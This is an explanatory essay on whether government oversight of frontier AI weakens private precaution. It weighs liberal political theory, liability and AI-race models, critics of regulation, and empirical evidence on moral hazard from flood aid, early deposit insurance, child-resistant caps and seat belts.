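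The Nordic countries are an obvious difficulty for the broader claim that large welfare states weaken civic life, because they combine extensive public welfare with high trust in strangers and high membership of associations. That doesn't prove that welfare spending strengthens civic life, since people who already trust each other may be more willing to pay for it. A better test would follow the same places as public provision grew or shrank. It would also have to measure different kinds of private effort separately, because people might spend less time nursing sick neighbours while joining more clubs and campaigns. Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about AI companies, which have paid staff and commercial reasons to act.

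The argument has some historical support. Taylor drew on the anarchist writer Peter Kropotkin, who held that from the late fifteenth century European states spent three hundred years removing the institutions through which villages and towns had helped their members. If Kropotkin was right, states destroyed some of the alternatives to state help. Taylor acknowledged that the state's part in the decline of communities is hard to separate from that of industrial capitalism.

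But states have also created associations. Tocqueville observed that American law made citizens work together daily by setting up small bodies for local administration in every county and village. He called political associations "large free schools" where people learned to organise, and noted that civil associations were rare in countries that banned political ones. Mill's favourite example of practical education, the jury, exists only because the state summons people to serve on it. A law's effect on citizens' capacity to act therefore depends a good deal on whether it gives them something to do. A law that sent outside researchers into AI companies to check the companies' work would give those researchers practice they could not otherwise get.

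### What these writers left to the state

Humboldt's case against state help did not cover harm that people do to each other. In a later chapter of *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, he wrote that the state must restrict an action when it is likely enough to violate other people's rights, given the size of the injury and how much freedom the restriction would take away. He also thought that when the danger was pressing, the state could not wait to see whether citizens would take precautions themselves. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls under this exception, even on Humboldt's very narrow view of government.

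He still preferred voluntary agreements where people could reach them. He thought enlightened neighbours might agree to allow dangerous manufacturing only at certain times and places, and would keep to the agreement better than to a law because they had chosen it. But the people agreeing in his example are the ones in danger, while an agreement among AI developers would leave out most of those at risk.

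For professions that ordinary people cannot judge, such as medicine, Humboldt wanted the state to examine practitioners who volunteered and certify those who passed, but not to ban the rest. He feared that certifying more occupations would make people rely too readily on others' knowledge. California's scheme for certifying AI verifiers likewise leaves developers free not to use them.

Mill would let the state do considerably more. He thought it undeniable in principle that the state could make employers take sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous jobs. His discussion of poisons is especially relevant to AI, which also has both useful and criminal uses. He accepted compulsory warning labels, and suggested that sellers might have to record the buyer's name and address, the date, the quantity and the stated purpose. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate in every case,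 because that would make it expensive or impossible for honest buyers to get what they needed. He also wanted the state to make sure that every child learned, by holding public examinations and fining negligent fathers, but to leave most of the teaching to others.

Mill's general test was whether government encourages people's own efforts or "substitutes its own activity for theirs". He recommended spreading power as widely as efficiency allowed, while having central government collect information and share it. SB 53's requirements that companies write a safety framework and report serious incidents seem acceptable by this standard, because companies still have to do the safety work and the state can learn from many of them at once. A public laboratory would fail the test if it took over work that companies could do themselves.

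### Learning from errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to technological risk. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), denying that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He argued that demanding guarantees against error would rule out anything new.

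Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. One is anticipation, which means predicting harms and preventing them. Wildavsky called it "a mode of control by a central mind", as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book. The other is resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. People who run many small trials find errors that no planner foresaw, and become better at coping with surprises. People long protected from a risk may be more vulnerable when conditions change. A central authority that prevents small failures may therefore also prevent people from learning how to handle large ones.

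Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. If each trial carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through 100 trials without one is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually the better strategy. It also matters who survives, since a society can rebuild after a bridge collapse that killed the people on it.

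For AI, this favours trial and error for a chatbot that gives wrong refund advice, and anticipation for a model that could help cause an epidemic. Many risks lie between these, where learning depends on somebody noticing the error. Nobody could learn from the AI hacking that alarmed California officials, for instance, until somebody noticed it. Duties to report incidents can therefore make trial and error work better, as long as the reports reach others who face the same problem.

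### Dependence on technology companies

Tocqueville's warning can also apply to companies. In *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government*, an essay for the Heritage Foundation, Crawford (2024) applies Tocqueville's phrase "immense tutelary power" to technology platforms and AI. Crawford argues that as machines take over tasks that require skill, "our own capacity for intelligent action atrophies", and people then call for more automation. This is the same spiral Tocqueville described, with companies in place of the government. Crawford offers examples and philosophical argument but does not measure any loss of skill, so the argument has the same gap in evidence as Tocqueville's.

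It does lead to a different policy. Crawford says he has little faith in the permanent bureaucracy, but he suggests that citizens may want their elected government to regulate the attention economy. Tocqueville would have had some sympathy. He wanted democratic governments to be "active and powerful", and thought that the worst form of the despotism he feared would give all the powers of government to an unaccountable person or group. Unlike voters, who can remove a government, most users of an AI model have no say in who runs the company that made it.

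Mill's worry about expertise also applies to companies. He thought a bureaucracy that absorbed all the ablest people would sink into routine, because nobody outside it would know enough to criticise it. In frontier AI, a few companies have much of the expertise. If a government left safety entirely to those companies, users and citizens would not become more self-reliant. They would still depend on someone else's judgement, and fewer people would be able to check it.

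## The case for public oversight of powerful AI, and doubts about the state

The main arguments for public oversight of AI concern precautions that companies have too little reason to take on their own. This weakens the worry that relying on government reduces private responsibility, because government cannot displace precautions that nobody was going to take. Critics who doubt that government would do any better have good reasons to expect short-sighted, arbitrary or self-serving rules, but they mostly do not claim that such rules make companies or citizens passive.

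### Harm to outsiders, and companies that could not pay for it

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Customers can partly protect themselves from a dangerous product by refusing to buy it. The legal economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that if customers knew products' risks perfectly, they would pay less for riskier ones, and makers would take the right amount of care even without the threat of lawsuits. People who never bought the product cannot apply this pressure. If a terrorist uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer.

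Liability can give a company a reason to protect these people, but only up to the amount the company can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and that spending $2 billion on safety would cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so society would gain $5 billion for the $2 billion spent. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, its own expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. That saving is less than the $2 billion cost, so the company would not spend the money.

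Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines as lacking the assets to compensate victims fully. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the problem in general terms. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it would do. Society wants to minimise

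*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A company with assets *y*, which has a probability *q* of facing a lawsuit if it causes harm, will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Victims might not sue if the harm is hard to trace or each of them has lost only a little. In the example, a company that was certain to face a lawsuit would spend the $2 billion only if it had at least $400 billion to lose. If the chance of a lawsuit were below 40%, no company would spend it, however rich.

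The largest technology companies are worth more than $400 billion, so inability to pay for harm is a stronger reason to oversee smaller developers than to oversee these companies. But no company could pay for the worst harms, and lawsuits would be impossible after a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

A regulator can require the $2 billion precaution in advance, whatever the company's assets. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that lawsuits need regulation alongside them because courts act only after the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says courts have a vital role in dealing with many harms from AI but are weakest at governing how companies develop frontier models.

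Regulation can go wrong because officials usually know less about a company's risks than the company does. If the $2 billion had cut the chance of disaster only to 0.9%, society would have received $1 billion in benefits, and a regulator who required the spending would have wasted the other $1 billion. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also counts administrative costs and concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

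Often the best policy is to use both regulation and liability. A company then takes as much care as the rule requires, or more if fear of lawsuits would lead it to. In Shavell's model, a rule therefore never reduces care, because a company that was already doing more than the rule requires is still liable and so still has reason to exceed it. This assumes that companies respond only to costs, and that courts do not excuse a company for having followed the rule.

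Where liability is very weak, every company does exactly what the rule requires. The developer in the example would have spent nothing on the extra precaution without a rule, and would spend the required $2 billion under one. It would be taking more care than before, though an observer who saw it doing only the legal minimum might think it had lost its sense of responsibility.

### Competitive pressure to cut safety

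Competition can lead companies to take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

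Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But if it would have won anyway, it has made disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

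*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more hostility therefore mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everybody's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
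|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, but it can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

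The model has no regulator, but it shows why the teams might want one. Five fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities settle on a safety level of 0.4. Since they all cut safety equally, none gets ahead, and each values its prospects at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If a rule forced all five to be fully safe, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, but its prospects would be worth 0.2. A team that wanted to be careful could do so without falling behind, because the rule would bind its rivals as well.

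A law that makes companies disclose more need not speed up the race. In the model of the race, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, and a law can require companies to publish their safety practices without making them reveal how close they are to their next AI system. *AI race*, an overview article, warns that believing ignorance is safer might itself encourage secrecy and make trust harder to build.

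The model also assumes that the first team to succeed wins the whole prize. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. If so, coming first is worth less, and teams have less reason to cut corners to do it. A rule also helps only if it covers all the serious competitors, which is difficult when some are abroad or work for an army.

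### Checking the companies, and having a say

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI model is safe. Buyers who cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one will not pay more for the careful one's product, so the extra care earns nothing. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but also that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They therefore recommend starting mostly with general principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They warn that detailed rules written too early can go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

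Private organisations could do much of the checking if companies gave them access. Ojha reports in *Please Look Up* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body that would test frontier models before release and that the industry would fund but not govern. Hassabis modelled the idea partly on FINRA, a private regulator of the American securities industry. A government can add the power to make a reluctant company hand over its model.

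Even if companies judged every AI risk correctly, the public would still deserve a say in AI development, because the companies would be deciding how much danger other people must live with. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that choices about technology affect public order. Winner warned that once a technology is entrenched, people who object to what it requires are dismissed as "dreamers and fools".

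These choices now rest mostly with companies. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. People who object to this want AI controlled by someone they can hold to account, so an official voters cannot remove would not satisfy them.

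### Whether governments have better incentives

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that companies' incentives are far from perfect but sees little reason to think governments would improve them. Most of the damage from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect it, as they have neglected public debt and climate change. Governments also want powerful AI for their armies. They regulated civilian nuclear technology strictly while racing each other to build bombs, and the nuclear power industry stagnated.

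Tabarrok adds that governments favour well-organised groups. At a 2023 congressional hearing on AI, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the singer Garth Brooks. One senator quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, describing superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs.

Tabarrok thinks even a successful campaign for regulation can backfire. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which Tabarrok says now obstructs clean energy because it has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms.

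A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would then trust firms, which care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms take a longer view than politicians because an asset's price reflects its future earnings. A retiring farmer will not ruin the soil because that would lower the farm's price, but a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This reply works for damage that reduces the company's own value, but not for most of the damage in the $2 billion example, because a buyer of the developer would also have no more than $100 billion to lose. Cousin_it also objected that democracy would be pointless if politicians followed only their self-interest, yet voters do elect people who look beyond their own terms.

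Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with the direction of AI policy, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think the world is in even more danger without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He had thought companies would probably capture the regulators, turning them to the industry's ends, so he wanted narrow rules that were harder to corrupt. At a minimum, he wanted developers to have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish a justification for their claims about their AIs' goals and constraints, so that everyone could see if the evidence was weak. California's SB 53 partly meets this minimum, but developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to a state office instead of the public.

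The AI researcher Richard Ngo's view was closer to Tabarrok's. Ngo had seen little written analysis of how regulatory capture could increase the risk from AI, and distrusted the argument that a desperate situation justifies trying a bad remedy. Ngo thought regulation strong enough to satisfy the most worried people could lead to totalitarian government, or leave AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe.

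Kokotajlo and Ngo disagree partly about how likely a disaster is without regulation, and partly because they have different kinds of regulation in mind. Ngo fears measures that give the state great power over AI. Those fears have little bearing on a duty to publish, which is what Kokotajlo mainly wanted.

### Rules written before the harm is known

The economist John Cochrane thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for AI. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes an essay in which Cochrane argues that no one has ever foreseen the social consequences of a new technology. Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. In his view, regulators lack information, their rules have unintended effects, and established companies use those rules to keep out competitors.

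Cochrane also fears censorship. In the Cato Institute's *AI*, a 2026 podcast, he predicted that an official with the power to approve chatbots before release would begin by asking them who won the 2020 election. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* quotes his conclusion that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". In the passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he proposes instead to enforce the rule of law, keep markets competitive, and rely on institutions such as the media and universities to find and fix problems as they occur.

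Like Wildavsky's trial and error, this approach fails when people cannot recover from the first error. Waiting has another drawback, which Just Security explains with a dilemma David Collingridge described half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what to control until the harm is clear, and by then control is slow and expensive. Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions flexible or reversible. A duty to report incidents fits that advice well, since a legislature can easily repeal it and in the meantime it produces the information Cochrane says is missing.

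Cochrane also asked which market failure would justify regulation. He was criticising an open letter about AI's economic effects, especially job losses, and the question was fair in that context. For catastrophic risk, the answer is harm to outsiders and companies' inability to pay for it, both textbook market failures.

Cochrane's question about who decides is harder to answer. The economist Daron Acemoglu had warned that leaving entrepreneurs to safeguard institutions risked "more destruction than we bargained for", and Cochrane asked who "we" was. Acemoglu still does not share Cochrane's optimism, and told Fortune (2026) that he would not go along with "some inchoate belief that everything will work out fine". But particular officials would have to exercise any public power over AI, and Acemoglu's warning about entrepreneurs does not establish that those officials would be more careful.

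### Criticism of government conduct in 2026

In 2026, critics of AI regulation could point to actual government conduct. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. Judging by their title, they favor rational regulation over no regulation.

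Nick Gillespie, writing in Reason that June, argued that consumers would be the ones to suffer from federal controls on AI. He recalled that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg admitted that a large company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a small one might struggle. Just Security, which supports regulation, agrees that the biggest companies ask for it partly to raise their competitors' costs. This objection is strongest against a licence that every developer would need, and weaker against California's and New York's laws, whose main obligations don't apply to smaller developers.

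In *Locked Down*, Leicht is more concerned about which part of the government takes charge. The 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models matter to national security, and gives the government a way to see them early. Leicht says no law obliges developers to hold back a model when officials ask. They do so anyway because they fear something worse, such as the export controls that took one of Anthropic's models off the market. Leicht expects officials to learn that they can delay a release by testing the model slowly. As more information becomes classified, intelligence agencies will be able to argue that only they are competent to judge.

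But Leicht thinks that the security risks are real and that some government control is inevitable. Leicht proposes dividing the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a law soon so that Congress can restrain the executive, and building up independent evaluators who are better at testing models than the NSA. These measures would leave public oversight in place.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, so they think restricting models gains a few months' delay at most, and that governments would need ever wider powers to keep the restrictions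 working. They would rather make society harder to damage, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology and helping schools and hospitals test their computer defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might give defenders a few months, which could still be valuable if defenders used them well. Their own proposal also relies heavily on the state to fund and coordinate these defences, and they admit that the American government is not known for doing this well.

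Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, draws on the Covid pandemic to argue that companies that make mistakes face lawsuits, competitors and a loss of reputation, while governments can redescribe their failures as necessities and tend to keep their emergency powers. This contrast is fair for everyday mistakes but much weaker for catastrophes, because lawsuits deter less when the harm exceeds a company's assets, and competition can push a company to cut safety. Governments' tendency to keep emergency powers is a good reason to put an end date on them.

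### Regulating badly and making others passive

None of these criticisms depends on private effort falling. If Tabarrok is right, governments will start arms races and pass misdirected laws even if every company stays as careful as it was. If Cochrane is right, regulators will stop people from building useful things, which is different from making them careless.

A good regulator can also make others passive. In the earlier example, the inspectors did their job well and the company still relaxed, but the public was safer than before. Anyone who objects to the company's passivity must do so for its own sake or because of what will happen when the inspectors leave.

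Each complaint also needs its own evidence. We can judge whether a government regulates badly by looking at what its rules require and whether harm falls, but to judge whether regulation makes companies passive, we would have to compare their efforts with what they would have done without regulation. Delays to solar farms under an environmental law, for example, don't show whether builders have stopped caring about the environment.

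An arbitrary regulator and a complacent company also call for different remedies. Courts, legislatures and independent evaluators can restrain the regulator, but they will not make the company test its models. Keeping the company liable might lead it to do so, though that would not make the regulator less arbitrary.

The two complaints are partly in tension. People who can see that a government is incompetent have little reason to relax their own efforts, so a bad regulator weakens private effort most when people wrongly trust it. Leicht comes closest to making both complaints. Besides criticising the security agencies, Leicht predicts that developers frightened by their own technology will find it hard to resist "the comfort of abdicating some responsibility to the government". If that prediction is right, developers should cut back their own safety work once an agency begins to test their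 models.

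## When public protection lowers private precaution

People sometimes take less care when a government covers their losses or makes something safer, but the size of the effect varies widely. American seat belt laws saved lives with little sign that drivers became more reckless. Early deposit insurance encouraged banks to take risks that helped to ruin them. The argument about AI succeeds only if the effect is as strong as it was in banking, where the loss of caution did more harm than the protection did good.

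### Why people take less care

Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of taking an amount of care *x*, *p*(*x*) the chance of a loss, *L* the size of the loss, and *s* the share of it that somebody else pays. A household that considers only its own costs will choose *x* to minimise

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)(1 − *s*)*L*.

The household keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. A higher *s* reduces the saving but not the cost, so the household stops sooner, an effect called moral hazard.

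Suppose, with invented figures, that a household could lose $100,000, and that spending *x* dollars a year on care makes the chance of this 10/(100 + *x*). The chance is 10% with no care and 1% with $900 of care. If public protection removes a share *s* of the household's expected loss, the household minimizes its total expected cost by spending 1,000√(1 − *s*) − 100 dollars a year on care, or nothing if that figure is negative.

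| Share somebody else pays | Spending on care | Chance of loss | Care plus expected loss, whoever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $900 | 1% | $1,900 |
| **75%** | $400 | 2% | $2,400 |
| **96%** | $100 | 5% | $5,100 |
| **100%** | $0 | 10% | $10,000 |

Compensation does most of its harm when it covers the last part of the loss. A household that still pays a quarter of the loss takes a fair amount of care, while one that pays nothing takes none. Compensation can still be worthwhile because it saves people from ruin, a benefit the table doesn't include.

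Making something safer works differently, because it lowers the chance of harm directly. Suppose the household pays for its own losses and the government supplies a device that halves the chance of loss at every level of care. If the household kept spending $900 on care, the chance would fall from 1% to 0.5%. But care now prevents less loss, so the household cuts its spending to $607, and the chance falls only to 0.71%. The household is still safer than before, but the spending cut has undone about two-fifths of the device's benefit. Economists would call this a partial offset. In a full offset, the cut would undo all of the benefit.

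A household that overestimates the device can do even worse. If it thinks the device cuts the chance of loss to a tenth, it will spend only $216 on care. The true chance of loss is then 1.58%, higher than without the device. The lulling effect is most dangerous when people overestimate their protection.

### Disaster aid and flood insurance

After a flood, the American government may give households grants for uninsured damage or lend them money at low interest. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compared both kinds of aid with household insurance purchases between 2000 and 2011. Grants reduced the average amount of cover people bought the next year by $4,000 to $5,000. That was more than the average grant of $2,984, but only about 3% of average cover. Loans had no systematic effect.

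Grants did not change the share of households with an insurance policy either, probably because the government requires people who receive aid to buy one. Kousky and colleagues do not know what would have happened without that requirement.

It is hard to tell whether aid caused these changes, since well-insured places need less aid. An earlier study of Florida, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013), used elections to isolate the effect of aid. Federal aid tends to be more generous in election years and in closely contested places, and an election should not otherwise affect how much flood insurance people want. Cover fell by nearly $18,700 per policy where average grants were in the top quarter, and rose by more than $20,500 where they were in the bottom quarter. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people come to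 believe aid can replace insurance when grants are large, and learn that it can't when grants are small.

Other studies disagree about whether aid reduces the number of people who insure. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for public clean-up and rebuilding reduced the share of households with flood insurance. But *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2% more policies in the year after a county received federal money. The disaster itself may explain some of that increase. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* found that flood insurance purchases rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and that the effect disappeared within three years.

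These studies are also an imperfect test of private precaution. Insurance pays for flood damage without preventing it, and a household that buys less cover may still protect itself in other ways, such as by raising its furnace off the basement floor. Nearly all residential flood insurance in the United States comes from a federal programme, so people who relied on grants were partly swapping one kind of government help for another.

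A policy of refusing aid would not necessarily make people more careful, because they might not believe the government would follow it. The Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program* calls this the Samaritan's dilemma. A government that wants people to insure themselves has to commit in advance to not helping, and then keep that commitment when voters see pictures of the victims.

### Deposit insurance before 1930

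Eight American states passed laws between 1907 and 1917 to insure deposits in the banks they chartered. National banks, which held federal charters, could not join. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) uses this exclusion to compare insured and uninsured banks operating in the same places at the same time.

Calomiris and Jaremski's *Stealing Deposits* (2016), an earlier version of the study, covers about 11,000 banks and also compares them with banks in neighbouring states. It estimates that by 1920 deposit insurance and the trends around it had raised deposits at insured banks by 15.6%, while national banks in the same states had lost 13.8%. Insured banks used the money to lend more. Insurance lowered their ratio of cash to assets by 3.5% and their ratio of capital to assets by 2.6%, so they had less to draw on if loans went bad. National banks in those states raised both ratios.

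The insured banks could do this because their depositors had stopped monitoring them. Depositors choosing among uninsured banks favoured those with more capital, fewer loans and less foreclosed property, but among insured banks these differences had almost no effect on where people put their money. Insurance gave depositors little reason to keep checking.

Insured banks lent heavily in farming areas where the First World War had pushed up crop prices. When prices fell after 1920, all the insurance systems suspended operations, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas. No state had guaranteed the insurance funds. Like the household that misjudged its device, depositors had relied on more protection than they actually had.

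Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but their systems did not start operating until 1911 and 1916, respectively. State bank deposits jumped relative to national bank deposits only once the funds were active. This is evidence against the idea that merely expecting government help is enough to change behaviour. The delay also makes it less likely that a local boom caused both the laws and the growth.

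A smaller study by Felipe Aldunate found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risk. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that it covered only three pairs of states, for one year before and one year after insurance began. Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Their own estimate of the fall in cash ratios is far smaller when they leave out the war years, so the effect of insurance on risk-taking may not show until banks have a tempting risk to take.

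Poor design made the problem worse. Banks paid only a small share of their deposits into the funds, the charge did not reflect how much risk they took, and state supervision was weak. The effects were generally smaller in Kansas, where joining was voluntary and many of the safer banks stayed out. This case supports the claim that public protection can reduce private caution enough to outweigh its benefits, but it doesn't show that government should have done less. Stricter supervision, or premiums that rose with risk, might have restored some of the pressure that depositors no longer applied.

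### Child-resistant caps

People may rely on safer products instead of taking precautions themselves. Viscusi's *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no clear evidence that the American consumer safety regulator had made products significantly safer. His earlier 1984 study examined a 1972 rule requiring protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and the number of children swallowing painkillers rose above its earlier trend. He concluded that parents had become less careful with medicines in general, including those without protective caps.

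Some parents may have left the caps off because they were hard to open, and some may have kept bottles within a child's reach because they thought the bottles were childproof. The lulling effect refers only to the second response, in which parents felt safer. A better cap would have addressed the first. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* describes some buyers of liquid laundry capsules who leave the packs open or store them where children can reach them.

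Later estimates are much more favourable. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported a study by Gregory Rodgers of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Rodgers credited the caps with a 45% fall in young children's annual deaths from swallowing prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* put the total at about 700, including aspirin. That estimate allows for the general fall in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much medicine people used.

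These findings may be compatible, because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* explains that the caps mainly delay a child, which gives an adult time to step in. A child who opens a bottle slowly might swallow fewer tablets and survive. The same review says more than half of child poisonings still involve containers that meet the standard. But if most medicines come in such containers, we would expect a share that high even if the containers work well.

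The estimate that child-resistant caps saved 700 lives does not show whether parents became less careful. It covers only medicines that had to have the caps, so it would miss any extra deaths from other products that parents had become careless with. Those deaths would have to number in the hundreds to offset the lives saved.

### Cars and seat belts

The best-known claim that reduced private precaution fully offsets the benefit of public protection concerns cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after safety regulation began. According to Robertson's (1977) summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that regulation saved people inside cars, but that more deaths among people outside them cancelled the benefit.

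Economists who repeated the analysis mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers changed.

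*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, gives the theory a better test. If wearing belts makes drivers careless, deaths should rise among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the belts don't protect. Some earlier studies had found such a rise, but people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav had data on every American state from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them adopted seat belt laws at different times. They used the laws to separate the effect of wearing belts from the effect of dangerous roads, and found no significant change in deaths among people outside cars.

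Their figures put annual deaths at about 35,000 inside vehicles and about 5,000 outside them. A 5% fall in deaths inside vehicles would save 1,750 lives, so deaths outside would have to rise by 35% to cancel it. The fall in deaths inside vehicles already accounts for any people in cars killed by drivers' carelessness.

A partial offset is harder to rule out. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. More careless driving could explain part of the gap, but so could an overestimate of how well belts work. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022), Anderson, Liang and Sabia extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no increase in deaths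 outside vehicles, but a few did, including three of four population-weighted estimates for states that had strengthened an existing law.

Racing drivers may respond to safety measures differently from ordinary drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One between 1963 and 1973 and estimated that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. A racing driver who turns extra safety into speed can win a race, whereas a commuter saves only a few minutes. Competing AI companies face a similar temptation if a safety measure lets them release a riskier model sooner.

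### Whether people check AI less when it carries a label

AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) applies the lulling argument to AI by comparing AI regulation to the nineteenth-century rules that made a man with a red flag walk in front of every car. It argues that people who relied on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars, and that AI regulation may give the public the same false sense of security. The post offers no evidence about what pedestrians did. The flag also held cars to walking pace, so people would have needed that skill only after the rule was relaxed.

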